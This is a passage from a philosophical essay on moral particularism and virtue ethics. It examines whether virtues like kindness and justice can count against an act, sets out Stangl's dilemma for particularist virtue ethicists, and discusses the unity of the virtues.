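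But Swanton also thinks that what makes an act virtuous varies with context. A large donation made grudgingly may be generous when people are in great need, while a grudging gift to a friend may not be. By the same reasoning, insisting on the rule might be just in a court but not at a family tea. If so, the mother's act wasn't just, and it isn't an example of justice making an act worse.

Sandis's objection also leaves out the lesson about generosity. Suppose the mother isn't obsessive and has simply forgotten her resolution. She makes the boys swap because it is fair, and she teaches the younger one to mind about the size of his piece. Her motive is now good, but she still undermines the lesson by enforcing fairness. This version avoids the objection about motive, though one can still say that the swap's fairness counted slightly in its favour but the harm to the children's education counted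 for more.

In *A Particularist but Codifiable Virtue Ethics*, Swanton still holds that reasons expressed in thick virtue concepts can change valence.

### Looking for a cleaner case

Sandis says that a particularist virtue ethicist needs a case in which an act is "all the worse for being just or kind", and he suggests several. In one, I buy a friend a present on impulse. He says it would be vicious to check that the present was consistent with just treatment of all my friends. That seems right, but the fault is in the checking, and the present is no worse if it happens to be fair to my other friends.

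Sandis also discusses the parable of the Prodigal Son, in which a father holds a feast for his younger son, who has come home after squandering everything. The older son, who never disobeyed, complains that he has had no such feast. As Sandis reads it, the father replies that his lost son has been found, without claiming that the feast is just. The story may show that a complaint about justice can be out of place within a loving family, but it doesn't show that the feast would have been worse if it had been fair to both sons.

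Sandis gives the example of a judge who would act unjustly if he passed the kindest possible sentence. The prisoner's relief at a light sentence might count in its favour but weigh less than justice, or it might be irrelevant to the judge's task. On either view, the kindness of a light sentence doesn't count against it.

Dancy's torturer is a better starting point. Suppose an assistant wipes the torturer's brow in front of the victim. Even if he does it mechanically, as part of his job, he is helping with something terrible. His act seems worse still if he does it tenderly, because he is sorry to see the torturer uncomfortable, and the victim could reasonably resent the tenderness in particular. Removing the tenderness would improve the act, which was not true of the nurse's kindness. The objection to the mother's motive is also harder to apply here, since the assistant acts from ordinary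 sympathy.

A defender of constant valence might deny that the assistant is really being considerate, because true consideration doesn't extend to torturers at work. But if an act counts as considerate only when consideration is appropriate, then "consideration always counts in favour" is true merely by definition, much like "murder is always wrong".

A more promising reply is that the tenderness adds an insult to the victim, which far outweighs the tiny good of the torturer's comfort. Väyrynen describes a reply of this sort, on which considerateness might be such a small good here, and helping an evil purpose such an obvious evil, that calling the act good in any way would be true but misleading. Whether this is convincing depends on whether a torturer's comfort at his work has any value. If it has none, the act's considerateness seems to be either no reason at all or a reason against the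 act.

The example of the tender assistant therefore makes it plausible that consideration, and perhaps kindness, can change valence, but does not prove it. No example makes this as plausible for justice, and Kirchin himself allows that justice may never change valence.

### What a word conveys and what a feature does

Some apparent changes of valence are changes in how people use a word. "Frugal" is usually praise, but the philosopher Simon Blackburn recalls that people used it to condemn a former master of his Oxford college. Frugality was a serious fault in someone whose main job was dispensing hospitality.

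Väyrynen shows that this fact has several possible explanations. The word "frugal" might carry no evaluation, so that listeners work out from the situation whether the speaker means praise or blame. Calling someone frugal might always praise him as a person, even when the speaker is implying that he is a bad college master. Or the word's meaning might vary with context, just as what counts as "tall" does. Väyrynen concludes that such examples cannot show whether evaluation belongs to the meaning of thick words.

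Phrases such as "too tidy" and "not lewd enough" are even weaker evidence. A commander may find a soldier too courageous for a mission that suits cowards and save him for a more important one. Here "too courageous" means more courageous than the mission requires, and courage can still be a good quality.

Speakers can also disagree about what a thick word covers. Swanton imagines someone using cyanide to poison opossums that have overrun New Zealand forests. One observer calls this cruel because the animals suffer. Another, who knows that the poisoner is anguished about it and wants to save the coastal pohutukawa trees, replies that the act hurts the opossums but isn't cruel. The two observers may still agree completely about how much the animals' suffering counts against the act.

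Väyrynen separates the question of whether a speaker's evaluation is correct from the question of whether the language permits it. Someone who denies that a considerate act is always better for being considerate might be wrong without misusing the word "considerate". A speaker can correctly apply a word that usually expresses praise while rejecting the praise. Hume, for example, agreed that some people displayed humility and self-denial, but denied that these "monkish virtues" were virtues at all.

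This weakens arguments from meaning on both sides. If Dancy is right about the range of attitudes that thick concepts can express, a speaker may call an act considerate without praising it, but the fact that it was considerate may still have given someone a reason to do it. And if "kind" always expressed approval, that would only show how English speakers regard kindness, and they could be wrong about some cases.

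### The case for constant valence

McNaughton and Rawling accept variable valence for other features but not for thick ones such as justice and cruelty. Particularists can say that looking for justice and cruelty first is useful because they so often matter. McNaughton and Rawling reply, in a passage Kirchin quotes, that this misidentifies why these features matter, because "their counting is central to their being thick moral concepts." On their view, someone who treated cruelty as merely a common sign of wrongdoing would not understand what cruelty is.

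Roger Crisp makes the related objection that if any feature can count in any direction, it is surprising that some dominate moral thought while others hardly appear in it. He says that an extreme particularist can't explain why causing serious harm matters so often, while the fact that an action happened on a Tuesday never does. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge call this a threat to flatten the moral landscape. In *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), they argue that if pain and shoelace colour could each be a reason in a suitable context, there seems to be no deep difference between them.

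Crisp (2007) develops his criticism further in *Ethics without reasons?*, where he distinguishes a weak holism, which allows some reasons to stay constant, from a strong holism, which doesn't. He objects that Dancy's examples of changing valence use reasons that are not ultimate. Someone could apply this objection to the torturer by saying that kindness matters because it gives people a good that it is fitting for them to have. The kindness of wiping the torturer's brow may then count for nothing, while the deeper reason never changes. Crisp also finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Causing suffering is a descriptive feature, so if he is right, some features other than thick ones are constant too.

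McNaughton and Rawling's argument is strong evidence that people who understand cruelty expect it to count against an act. It is weaker evidence that cruelty always does so, for the reason Hume's example illustrates. Crisp's argument from frequency doesn't depend on the meanings of words, so it is harder for a thick particularist to answer.

### Default reasons

Particularists answer that some features are default reasons, which count in a given direction unless something in the situation interferes. Dancy says that someone may occasionally be the worse for being amusing, but only because something interferes "to prevent things from being the way one would expect." Swanton similarly accepts that virtues characteristically make acts right. On this view, kindness differs from shoelace colour, which does not count for or against an action by default.

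Kirchin defends this answer and tries to say what a default is. If today is Tuesday, he points out, that may be a reason to give a lecture, but only because of a timetable or some other arrangement. Kindness has a favourable valence without any such arrangement, before other features of the situation have their effect, though those features may then change that valence.

He criticises the idea that a feature's default is simply a matter of how often it counts for or against an action. The way kindness has counted in other cases can't give it the significance it brings to this one. Pleasure might have a favourable default even though people can enjoy so many bad things that, in most types of case, it doesn't count in favour of an act. Frequency can at best help philosophers guess which features have defaults.

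On another version of the idea, a default reason counts as it does under normal conditions. Väyrynen objects that "normal" can't just mean "usual" here, because lying might normally count against an act even in a society so corrupt that it rarely did. But then we can't tell how often something will count just from knowing that it is a default reason. That depends on what the world happens to be like, which a theory of reasons shouldn't try to settle. He adds that generalists can use default reasons too, so they don't support particularism over generalism.

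One might also object that Kirchin leaves defaults unexplained. He replies that particularists only have to show how their view allows some features to matter more than others, and that generalists don't have to explain where constant valence comes from either. Norman (2007), in *Particularism and Reasons*, finds changes of valence especially puzzling if reasons are pushes and pulls towards acting, and he thinks that talk of defaults only restates the puzzle. He proposes a different picture of reasons, on which words for virtues do more than supply reasons for acting. McKeever and Ridge argue that, apart from the most deflationary versions, ways of distinguishing default reasons from others are either implausible or too weak to keep the moral landscape from flattening.

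Kirchin suggests why the defaults of thick features are so hard to change. He says that evaluation is essential to such features and resists the effect of other features. With justice, the evaluation may be so strong that justice always counts in an act's favour. He considers this compatible with particularism, because justice would be constant owing to what it is, not because every reason has to be.

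This explanation creates a difficulty for thick particularists. If a favourable evaluation is essential to kindness, that explains why kindness usually counts in favour of an act, but it is harder to see how kindness could make an act worse. If the evaluation varies with context, as Dancy says, reversals are easy to understand, but we no longer have an explanation of why they are so rare. It may be reasonable to say that kindness counts in favour of an act by default, but thick particularists still have to explain how a feature with a favourable evaluation built into it can sometimes count against an act.

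### From changing reasons to the absence of principles

Even a convincing reversal would not show that moral thought can do without principles, since changes of valence might follow a rule, as they do on the Kantian view of happiness. McKeever and Ridge say that the argument from holism to particularism is either unsound or question-begging. A rule could also specify exactly when a thick feature changes valence. For example, a principle might be that consideration counts in favour of an act except when it comforts someone in the course of a serious wrong, in which case it counts against the act.

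A particularist may answer that no such list of exceptions could ever be complete. That may be true, but it is a further claim that needs its own defence. If holism already includes this claim, then a particularist who uses holism to argue against principles is assuming what they need to prove.

McNaughton and Rawling think that people could complete such lists for some features. In a passage quoted in *The Contextual Nature of Cognition and Dancy's Moral Particularism* (Lovas 2007), they say that a principle may identify a feature that always counts the same way under certain conditions. People don't usually spell out these conditions, but the list "is not open-ended, and it is knowable in advance."

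Other generalists use a hedge instead of a list. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposes principles that require an action unless something undermines, reverses, excludes or overrides the reason for it. According to Swanton, Dancy doesn't count this formula as a principle, because principles state reasons but not all the conditions that enable them. This reply depends on a narrow definition of a principle. A more serious objection is that the formula is nearly empty, because it amounts to saying that a reason counts unless something stops it.

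Väyrynen's own hedged principles are meant to avoid this problem. The hedge refers to whatever explains why the feature matters when it does. Suppose kindness matters because it responds to people's needs in a way that respects everyone involved. The principle would then be that kindness counts in favour of an act when it responds to needs in that way. The principle excludes tenderness towards a torturer in front of his victim, and helps to explain why this is an exception. Someone can understand such a principle without memorising its exceptions, much as a person who knows what promises are for can see why a promise extracted by threats may not bind. Recognising that a case is an exception still requires judgement.

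McKeever and Ridge favour something similar. They defend "default principles", which a review of their 2006 book, *Principled Ethics*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews classes as hedged principles.

Hedged principles do not refute particularism, since there may be no single explanation of why kindness matters, or none that anyone can state without further moral judgement. But they show that a generalist can accept changes of valence, even in thick features. Stangl's dilemma starts from the claim that justice and kindness can make an act worse, so it also applies to a generalist who builds such reversals into hedged principles.

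## Stangl's dilemma for virtue ethicists who accept particularism

In "A Dilemma for Particularist Virtue Ethics" (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 2008), Rebecca Stangl asks what virtue ethicists would have to accept if thick particularists are right that an act's justice, kindness or courage can sometimes make it worse. Virtue ethicists encourage people to develop the virtues, and Stangl raises the practical worry that if thick particularism is true, "the wisdom of this policy is put into question" (quoted by Sandis).

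Nearly everyone agrees that a good impulse can lead someone to act wrongly. On the usual view, the nurse who comforted a frightened patient during an emergency needs to become more alert to emergencies, but not less kind. Thick particularism allows for a different mistake, in which the kindness that attracts someone to an act is one of the things wrong with it. The person then errs because she is attracted to kindness, and making her kinder would make the error more likely. Stangl says that in such cases the virtue itself can lead a person to act wrongly.

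The policy may still be a good one despite this worry. Seat belts occasionally trap people in burning cars, but it is still wise to wear one. If kindness and honesty count against an act only rarely, as Dancy's remarks about default reasons suggest, people will usually act better for having learned to be kind and honest. But virtue ethicists explain right action through virtue, rather than treating the virtues merely as useful habits. If a virtue could lead someone wrong, they would need a further standard to tell when exercising it was good, and virtue would no longer be basic.

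### The argument in steps

One can reconstruct Stangl's argument as follows.

1. An act's honesty, courage, kindness or justice sometimes counts against it. (This is thick particularism.)
2. A person who has a virtue must have some motivation to perform acts of the corresponding kind.
3. Either the virtue moves her to perform such acts whenever she has the opportunity, or it moves her only when the feature in question is right-making.
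4. If it moves her whenever she has the opportunity, it will sometimes draw her to an act because of a feature that makes the act worse. She will then act well only if something else holds her back, which is an unattractive model of moral motivation.
5. If it moves her only when the feature is right-making, she must be able to tell when it is.
6. An act that is virtuous overall is never wrong, so whether a feature such as honesty is right-making depends on what the other virtues demand.
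7. If the virtue moves her only when the feature is right-making, then, having that virtue requires sensitivity to the demands of the others. This is a form of the unity of the virtues.
8. A virtue ethicist who accepts thick particularism must therefore accept either the unattractive model of motivation or the unity of the virtues.

Particularists can escape the dilemma by rejecting premise 1, as Tuck (2025) recommends in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*. He defines "helpful" as assisting someone when it is good to do so, which means that assistance is not helpful if it is wrong to give it. If the virtues are defined similarly, no virtue ever inspires a wrong act. Tuck accepts that this leaves open the more interesting question of when assisting someone deserves to be called helpful.

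Premise 2 is a modest claim. Stangl's example is that someone who was never motivated to act courageously could hardly have the virtue of courage.

One might object that premise 3 leaves out a middle possibility. Perhaps an honest person is usually moved to tell the truth, but the motive fades when she notices that something is wrong with the situation. If it fades in all the right cases, her honesty moves her only when honesty is right-making. If she misses some of those cases, her honesty still draws her in them towards an act that is worse for being honest. The middle possibility therefore combines the two options in premise 3 and has the problems of both.

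McDowell could accept the unity of the virtues without changing his view, because he already thinks that the separate virtues are aspects of one sensitivity. The dilemma is most serious for virtue ethicists who think that someone can be brave without being kind, or honest without being generous.

### Honesty in three situations

The idea that a virtue motivates the person who has it at every opportunity is old. Sandis quotes Montaigne, who wrote in the sixteenth century that one courageous deed doesn't prove a person valiant, because a valiant person would act that way on all occasions. The idea also fits the common view that an honest person always gives weight to the fact that something would be a lie.

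Stangl suggests that a particularist might understand virtue differently. Drawing on Dancy's account of thick concepts, she says that someone who has mastered the concept of courage can tell when an act's courage is right-making, when it is wrong-making and when it is irrelevant. Someone who also has the virtue of courage is moved to act courageously when courage is right-making. Sandis thinks this is a sensible route for a particularist. He points out that having the virtue of kindness doesn't require a person to act kindly while being assaulted.

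To compare the two readings, imagine an honest woman called Joan. A colleague is about to present a report with a serious error and needs Joan to tell her about it. A persecutor asks Joan whether a refugee is hiding in her house, and she knows that silence would give the refugee away. Joan also plays a card game in which bluffing is part of the fun, and an opponent asks whether she has a good hand. Suppose that honesty counts in favour of telling the colleague the truth, counts against telling the persecutor the truth, and doesn't count either way in the game.

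| Situation | How honesty counts | If Joan's honesty moves her at every opportunity | If it moves her only when honesty is right-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague needs to know about an error | For telling the truth | She wants to tell her | She wants to tell her |
| A persecutor asks about a refugee | Against telling the truth | She is drawn to tell him, and something else must stop her | She has no wish to tell him, and a settled disposition not to |
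| An opponent asks about her cards | Neither way | She is drawn to admit that her hand is poor | She bluffs without discomfort |

A follower of Ross would say instead that honesty is merely outweighed in the persecutor case. The example assumes, for the sake of argument, that thick particularists are right about the case.

Joan treats her colleague the same on both readings, so someone who knew her only at work could not tell which disposition she had. In the card game, a constant pull towards honesty would do little harm beyond making her a poor player. The persecutor's question makes the choice between the readings important.

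The second reading has an odd consequence. In Stangl's example, a courageous person has a stable disposition not to perform an act when its courage is wrong-making. She replies that thick particularists shouldn't find this any more paradoxical than their own claim that courage can make an act worse. Sandis finds her wording somewhat misleading, since the disposition is to act courageously when appropriate. Similarly, good drivers brake readily but have a settled disposition not to brake hard on ice, and these habits don't conflict.

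Gilbert Harman and John Doris doubt that people have stable character traits at all. Sandis reports that they recognise only much narrower ones, such as being kind when one has just found a dime. Their doubt is psychological, whereas Stangl's would arise even if Joan's honesty never wavered.

### The pull towards a wrong act

The unattractive model of motivation is most naturally the one that goes with the first reading, on which Joan's honesty moves her at every opportunity. One objection to this model, though Stangl might not put it this way, is that it turns virtue into continence, which virtue ethicists rank below full virtue. When the persecutor asks where the refugee is, Joan's honesty inclines her to tell him. If she is decent she will lie, but she has to overcome that inclination. The more honest she becomes, the stronger the inclination and the harder she will find it to protect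 the refugee.

Foot's account of difficulty makes this worse. On her view, overcoming a difficulty earns a person no extra credit if it comes from a flaw in her character. Joan's difficulty comes from her honesty, which is part of her character. A virtue ethicist who accepts the first reading must therefore say either that a virtue can be a flaw, or that some difficulties that come from a person's character don't reflect badly on her.

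Karen Stohr gives some support to the second answer in "Moral Cacophony: When Continence Is a Virtue" (2003). She rejects the usual view that a virtuous person finds acting well easy and pleasant, because a virtuous person will sometimes find the right act painful. Suppose a manager has to dismiss a hard-working employee to save a small firm. We would think less of her if she did it cheerfully, because pain would show that she understands what the employee is losing.

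This defence works better for Ross than for a thick particularist. If honesty still counts slightly in favour of telling the persecutor the truth, Joan's reluctance to lie responds to something of value, as the manager's pain does. But if honesty counts against telling him, she gives up nothing of value by lying. She might reasonably feel frightened, or sad that anyone has to hide from such a man, but she has no reason to regret not being honest.

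A thick particularist could offer the more modest defence that human dispositions are imprecise. Someone who has learned to dislike lying will probably feel uncomfortable even when a lie is entirely justified, but without that dislike she might be less reliable when the truth matters. This is plausible, and it would justify encouraging children to be honest even if their honesty occasionally inclined them to do the wrong thing. But this defence makes honesty a useful but inherently flawed trait, whereas virtue ethicists regard a virtue as an excellence.

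### Motives that don't match reasons

Another problem for the first reading comes from Michael Stocker's article "The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories" (1976). Stocker thinks a person's motives in a good life are in harmony with her reasons, meaning what she values and what she takes to justify her acts. He argues that modern ethical theories make this harmony hard to achieve. In his best-known example, you are recovering in hospital and your friend Smith comes to visit. You are touched, but Smith insists he came only because he thought it was his duty. His visit may be justified, but you would expect a friend to come for your sake.

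Smith's motive and your need for company at least both favour the visit, whereas on the first reading Joan's motive and her reasons conflict. She is drawn to telling the persecutor the truth because it is honest, but according to thick particularism its honesty is a reason not to do it. If she understood this, she would have to regard her attraction to honesty as a mistake on every such occasion, even though it was part of her virtue. A follower of Ross doesn't have this problem, because on Ross's view the honesty that attracts Joan to an act is always some reason to do it.

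### Whether she needs a separate concern for rightness

According to Premise 4, something else must hold Joan back. One candidate is a general desire to do whatever is right, which could restrain any of her virtues when it would lead her to act wrongly. But if this desire were her only motive for protecting the refugee, she would be like Smith at the hospital, acting because it was right and not because the man was in danger.

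It would also make encouraging the virtues look misguided. If Joan is reliable because she cares about doing what is right, teachers should presumably concentrate on cultivating that concern, and encourage honesty and kindness only as far as they help. Virtue ethics would then come close to the view it was meant to replace, in which people regulate their inclinations by a sense of duty.

But Joan doesn't need such a concern to do the right thing. Compassion for the refugee could stop her, and most people would explain a lie to a persecutor this way. Premise 6 suggests that a person who has all the virtues will always have such a motive available. If an act that is virtuous overall is never wrong, every wrong act must conflict with some virtue, and that virtue can give her a motive not to do it.

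This answer brings the two sides of the dilemma closer together. It doesn't imply the unity of the virtues, because it allows a person to have honesty without compassion. But her honesty would then be dangerous, because nothing in her character would stop her from telling the persecutor what he wants to know. She could rely on her honesty only if she also had the other virtues.

Even with all of them, she would need the right motive to be stronger on each occasion. If compassion always prevailed over honesty, Joan would protect the refugee, but she might also hide the error from her colleague to spare the colleague's feelings. Practical wisdom is the obvious candidate for adjusting the strength of her motives to the situation. It might strengthen Joan's compassion while her honesty still pulled the other way. She would then act well, but with the inner conflict that virtue ethicists associate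 with continence. Or it might remove the pull, just as danger ceases to give McDowell's courageous soldier a reason to leave. But then Joan's honesty would no longer move her at every opportunity, and the first reading would be false of her.

The first reading therefore doesn't commit a virtue ethicist to a separate concern for rightness. Its disadvantages are instead that Joan remains in conflict with herself, and that one of her virtues attracts her to an act because of a feature that makes it worse. Someone who regards the virtues as useful but imperfect traits could accept this, but it is a serious problem for anyone who follows Aristotle in ranking wholehearted virtue above continence.

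### Whether honesty still moves her on the second reading

On the second reading, Joan has no inclination to betray the refugee, so she has nothing to overcome. But honesty may not be what moves her when she does tell the truth. If she has to establish that honesty is right-making before it can move her, her real motive seems to be whatever convinced her that it is.

Loveless (2018), in *Principled Virtue*, raises a similar doubt about particularism in general. He imagines facing a stack of ungraded papers on a beautiful day. The work is dreadful and the students probably won't read his comments. He could finish quickly by throwing the papers in the air and grading each by where it landed, but he doesn't treat this as an option because it would be unfair. Loveless argues that particularism can't accommodate this ordinary way of thinking. If nobody can rely on general standards, he says, we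 should look at all of an act's merits and demerits in the circumstances rather than reject it because it is unfair.

A particularist can answer that throwing the papers is wrong because it is unfair. Particularists deny only that the teacher needs a guarantee that unfairness counts against every act. A driver stops at a red light without checking whether a police officer is waving the traffic through, although he would notice if one were. Similarly, a fair-minded teacher can immediately reject the idea of throwing the papers and still recognise an unusual case. This answer depends on unfairness counting against an act by default, so Loveless's objection is stronger against a particularist who rejects defaults.

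Tuck goes further and argues that kindness is never the reason for a truly virtuous person's act. Such a person acts because she judges that she ought to, and she bases that judgement on other facts about the situation. The fact that the act would also be kind may explain why people praise it, but it gives her no further reason to do it. If this is right, Joan's honesty has no influence on whether she tells her colleague about the error, since she has already decided to do so on other grounds.

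Part of the answer is that Stangl says a courageous person is motivated to perform a courageous act *when* its courage is right-making, not that she performs it *because* she has judged its courage to be right-making. A healthy person gets hungry when she needs food, but she eats because she is hungry and the soup smells good, without needing to conclude anything about what her body needs. Similarly, Joan may see that her colleague will be humiliated if nobody warns her, and simply tell her the truth. Being moved by facts like these may be a large part of being honest. McDowell makes a related point when he says that a kind person need not even have the concept of kindness.

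The same distinction helps answer Simon Keller's charge that virtue ethics is self-effacing. A moral theory is self-effacing if it implies that people should sometimes not be moved by the considerations that, on that theory, justify their acts. If a virtue ethicist says that an act is right because a virtuous person would do it, then visiting a friend in hospital for that reason seems as cold as Smith's visit from duty. The virtue ethicist can reply that a virtuous person visits because her friend is lonely, so anyone who wants to act as a virtuous person does should be moved by the friend's loneliness.

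The second reading is less natural when a virtue has to dispose a person against an act. It isn't enough for Joan to have no wish to tell the persecutor the truth, since without her honesty she might still tell him out of fear. On Stangl's account, she has a settled disposition not to tell him. If her motives fully matched her reasons, as Stocker would want, part of her motive for lying would be that telling the truth would be honest. Hardly anyone thinks like this; people who lie to persecutors are thinking about the person they are protecting.

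Such a thought makes more sense for kindness. The torturer's assistant might understandably refuse to wipe the torturer's brow precisely because it would be a kindness to him. The second reading therefore explains motivation believably in some cases where thick particularists think a virtue's usual valence is reversed, but its explanation is strained in others.

It also requires Joan to notice a great deal. Hunger can follow the body's needs because the body registers them. Similarly, for honesty to move Joan when her colleague needs the truth but not when the persecutor asks for it, she must somehow register the difference between the two situations. According to Stangl, to do this she must be sensitive to the demands of the other virtues, including compassion and justice.

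## Whether having one virtue requires having the others

If Joan needs a sense of what compassion and justice demand to be honest, then nobody can be honest while blind to the other virtues. Stangl regards this as a fairly strong version of the unity of the virtues, the thesis that having one virtue requires having the others. Many philosophers reject the thesis in its traditional form. Everyday experience seems to support them, since most people can think of someone who is generous but not very brave.

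### From changing valence to unity

Stangl assumes that an act that is virtuous overall is never wrong. So if an act's justice helps to make it wrong, the act must fail to meet the demands of some other virtue. A just person therefore has to know when such a failure changes how the act's justice affects whether the act is right. In a passage that Sandis quotes, Stangl concludes that having one virtue seems to require "at least some sensitivity to the demands of other virtues".

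If the torturer's assistant noticed only that the torturer was hot and uncomfortable, kindness would draw him towards wiping the torturer's brow. To feel no such pull, he has to grasp what the victim is suffering and how badly the torturer is wronging the victim, which are matters of compassion and justice.

The argument assumes that whatever reverses a virtue's usual contribution falls under some other virtue. Someone could object that some moral considerations fall outside every virtue. An act might then be virtuous in every respect and still be wrong, and a person could have all the virtues without being able to tell that it was wrong. But a virtue ethicist who said this would need a standard of right action besides virtue, so she has good reason to grant Stangl's assumption.

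### Versions of the thesis

In a footnote to *On Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse recalls a lost paper in which Chappell distinguished about thirty versions of the unity thesis. Four are enough to show how much Stangl's argument establishes. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest, with a generous woman as the example.

| Version | What it claims | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
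| One knowledge | All the virtues are the same thing, knowledge of the good | Her generosity and her courage are one state with two names |
| Mutual implication | Fully having any virtue requires fully having the rest | She is also brave, just and honest |
| Unity within areas of life | Having a virtue in one area requires having the others in that area | If she is generous to her colleagues, she is also just to them, but she may be unjust to her family |
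| Sensitivity | Having a virtue requires responding to what the others demand when they bear on it | She notices when a gift would be unfair, but she may be unjust when generosity isn't at issue |

The claim that all the virtues are a single form of knowledge goes back to Socrates. According to *What Knowledge is Necessary for Virtue?* (Bailey, 2010), this thesis also makes knowledge of the good sufficient for virtue. As *The unity of the virtues in Aristotle, in Alexander of Aphrodisias* explains, the classicist Gregory Vlastos distinguished the claim that the virtues are one from the claim that anyone who has one virtue has the others. The claims differ because two things can always occur together without being the same thing, as hearts and kidneys do in vertebrates.

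Aristotle argues in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that having any one virtue requires having the others. Badhwar (2014), in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, sets out Aristotle's argument in three steps: every virtue requires practical wisdom, practical wisdom is a single thing, and anyone who has it has all the virtues. The last step is less surprising given that practical wisdom lets a person see what matters, and each defect of character impairs that understanding. A coward, for example, tends to overrate danger, and a greedy man tends to overrate money.

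Badhwar rejects the claim that practical wisdom is a single thing that people have either in every area of life or in none. In an earlier paper, *The limited unity of virtue* (1996), she defends unity only within "domains", areas such as family and career that a person can keep psychologically separate. Many people in history made great sacrifices for noble causes but had surprising flaws as husbands or fathers. Badhwar adds that even the rare person who behaves well throughout everyday life is bound to believe some false theory about law or economics, which will mislead her when she votes or sits on a jury.

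Badhwar finds support in Aristotle's remark that some men who are cowards in war face the loss of money with confidence. Aristotle says they are brave only in the sense that they resemble men who are brave in battle. She replies that, whatever we call their good quality, they have practical wisdom about money and lack it on the battlefield.

But areas of life are not completely separate. Bailey points out that someone who has to divide goods or blame between friends and strangers can't be just to her friends without understanding what the strangers deserve. The areas can't be very small either, since Badhwar herself denies that generosity confined to sharing coloured buttons would be a virtue.

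### McDowell's argument and Watson's correction

McDowell's argument for unity assumes that a genuine virtue produces only right conduct. Kindness involves paying proper attention to people's feelings, but sometimes another person's rights matter more. Suppose a manager has promised one employee a week off, then gives it to another because he looks disappointed. Her gentleness has led her to act wrongly, so it can't be the virtue of kindness. To have that virtue, she would also need the sensitivity that makes up fairness, which is the ability to notice facts about rights and recognise when to act on them.

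McDowell concludes that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all, since the concerns of any of the virtues can arise together. He thinks words such as "kindness" and "fairness" describe different manifestations of "a single complex sensitivity" to what situations require. He claims that a virtuous person can tell what the one right answer is when a situation has one, but not that every situation does.

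Watson (1984), in *Virtues in excess*, accepts much of this reasoning but draws a weaker conclusion. According to Bailey, Watson's point is that a generous person must recognise what justice demands whenever it bears on generosity, but that a failure of justice elsewhere doesn't show that her generosity is defective. The manager might learn never to favour one employee at another's expense and still cheat on her taxes. McDowell's premises would then give no reason to deny that she is kind.

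Stangl's argument most directly supports this weaker conclusion. For Joan to know when honesty counts against telling the truth, she needs to be sensitive to compassion when honesty is at issue. This implies nothing about how she treats people in other situations. If she is honest only at work, as Badhwar's account allows, the argument requires even less of her.

However, she needs more of the other virtues as her honesty becomes more complete. A fully honest person has to get things right in every situation where honesty might matter, and some of those situations also call for compassion, justice, loyalty or courage. Bailey therefore thinks that Watson's correction makes little difference to the ideal of full virtue. Someone who never went wrong about honesty would already be far advanced in the other virtues, and it would be psychologically strange if she understood kindness only when honesty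 also mattered. So Stangl's "fairly strong" reasonably describes what perfect honesty requires, but ordinary honesty requires much less.

### Recognising what kindness asks without being kind

One might accept that Joan needs to recognise the demands of compassion but deny that she needs to be compassionate. A confidence trickster can be very good at noticing who is lonely and what would comfort them, and he uses this knowledge to rob them. If Joan had the same sort of knowledge, she could see that compassion forbids betraying the refugee. Her honesty could then no longer incline her to tell the truth, even though she didn't care what happened to him, and she would be honest without being compassionate.

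This would be impossible on McDowell's view that seeing clearly what a situation requires is enough to move a person. In a note, he explains that a contrary desire clouds a person's view of the situation, rather than blocking the effect of a clear view. The trickster, then, sees his victim's loneliness as an opportunity, whereas a kind person sees it as a reason to help. On this account, anyone who fully recognises the demands of kindness is already disposed to be kind.

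But Stangl's argument may not need such a clear view. McDowell allows that someone who fails to act well may "in a way" see what a virtuous person sees. Joan might have only this clouded awareness of the refugee's danger, yet it might be enough to stop her honesty from drawing her towards the truth. To answer this, McDowell would have to show that clouded awareness is too unreliable to guide her honesty from case to case. He also says that he discusses weakness of will only to show that philosophers shouldn't dismiss out of hand the view that virtue is knowledge.

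A more modest claim is that people tend to overlook what they don't care about. Badhwar describes experiments in which happy people were more likely to notice that someone needed help. In another experiment, 80 per cent of people helped an apparently injured man pick up his books, but only 15 per cent did so when a loud lawnmower was running. These experiments concern mood and noise rather than character, but they suggest that noticing a need depends on more than having the relevant concepts. Someone indifferent to other people's feelings would probably miss much of what a kind person notices. This gives us a reason to expect the virtues to develop together, but it doesn't prove that they must, since the trickster shows that there are exceptions.

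Stangl's argument alone shows that a person with one virtue must understand the others, but not that she must have them. It leads to a much stronger unity of the virtues if we add McDowell's view of motivation.

### Whether generalists face the same demand

Generalists also need to know about the other virtues. A follower of Ross thinks that kindness always counts in favour of an act, but she still has to recognise when something outweighs it. If she were the manager, she would have to understand why the promise matters more than the other employee's disappointment. A thick particularist in her place might conclude that her gentleness counted against the act. Both would need to understand fairness to see what was wrong with it.

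McDowell's argument confirms this. As Bailey reconstructs it, the argument relies on three claims: virtue produces only right conduct, the concerns of different virtues can arise in the same situation, and a virtue must remain stable when situations change. None of these is the claim that kindness or justice can change valence. A generalist who accepts all three is therefore committed to the unity of the virtues for the same reasons as a particularist, and can't object to particularism on the ground that it leads to unity.

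Generalists who reject the first claim, such as followers of Ross, are in a different position. Suppose Joan lacks compassion and tells the persecutor where the refugee is. They can call her honest but uncompassionate. On their view, there was nothing wrong with her honesty, because the truth of what she said was a real reason to say it, but with compassion she would have seen a much stronger reason to lie.

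A thick particularist who thinks that honesty moves an honest person only when it is right-making can't divide the blame like this. In this case honesty counted against telling the truth, so it should not have moved Joan, and her lack of compassion has made her honesty itself defective. On this view, she needs some grasp of the other virtues to be properly moved by honesty, whereas the follower of Ross thinks she needs it only to reach the right decision overall.

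A thick particularist also has to distinguish a virtue that is outweighed from one that has changed valence, because she has something to regret only in the first case. A virtuous person feels as well as acts appropriately, so she would need to know which case she was in. If changes of valence are as rare as Dancy suggests, this distinction seldom adds much to what she has to know.

### Unity without explicit knowledge

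Sandis is sympathetic to a weak unity of the virtues, but not to the picture of a just person consulting a mental list of the other virtues before acting, which Stangl's talk of knowing when justice is wrong-making may suggest. He prefers Dancy's idea that a person brings to a new situation only a "contentless ability to discern what matters where it matters". Sandis takes this ability to be a kind of know-how that doesn't reduce to knowing that certain things are true, although someone who has it may still need to reason. He concludes that the unity of the virtues is "not inferential but counterfactual", meaning that it concerns how a person would respond if things were different.

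In Bailey's example, a commander acts bravely in a battle where generosity never comes up. It would be bizarre to say that his courage that day depended on his being generous. But in a different situation, generosity might have affected what courage required. If he wouldn't have recognised this, Bailey says, he doesn't truly have the virtue of courage. She adds that merely never having been tested doesn't give a person a virtue.

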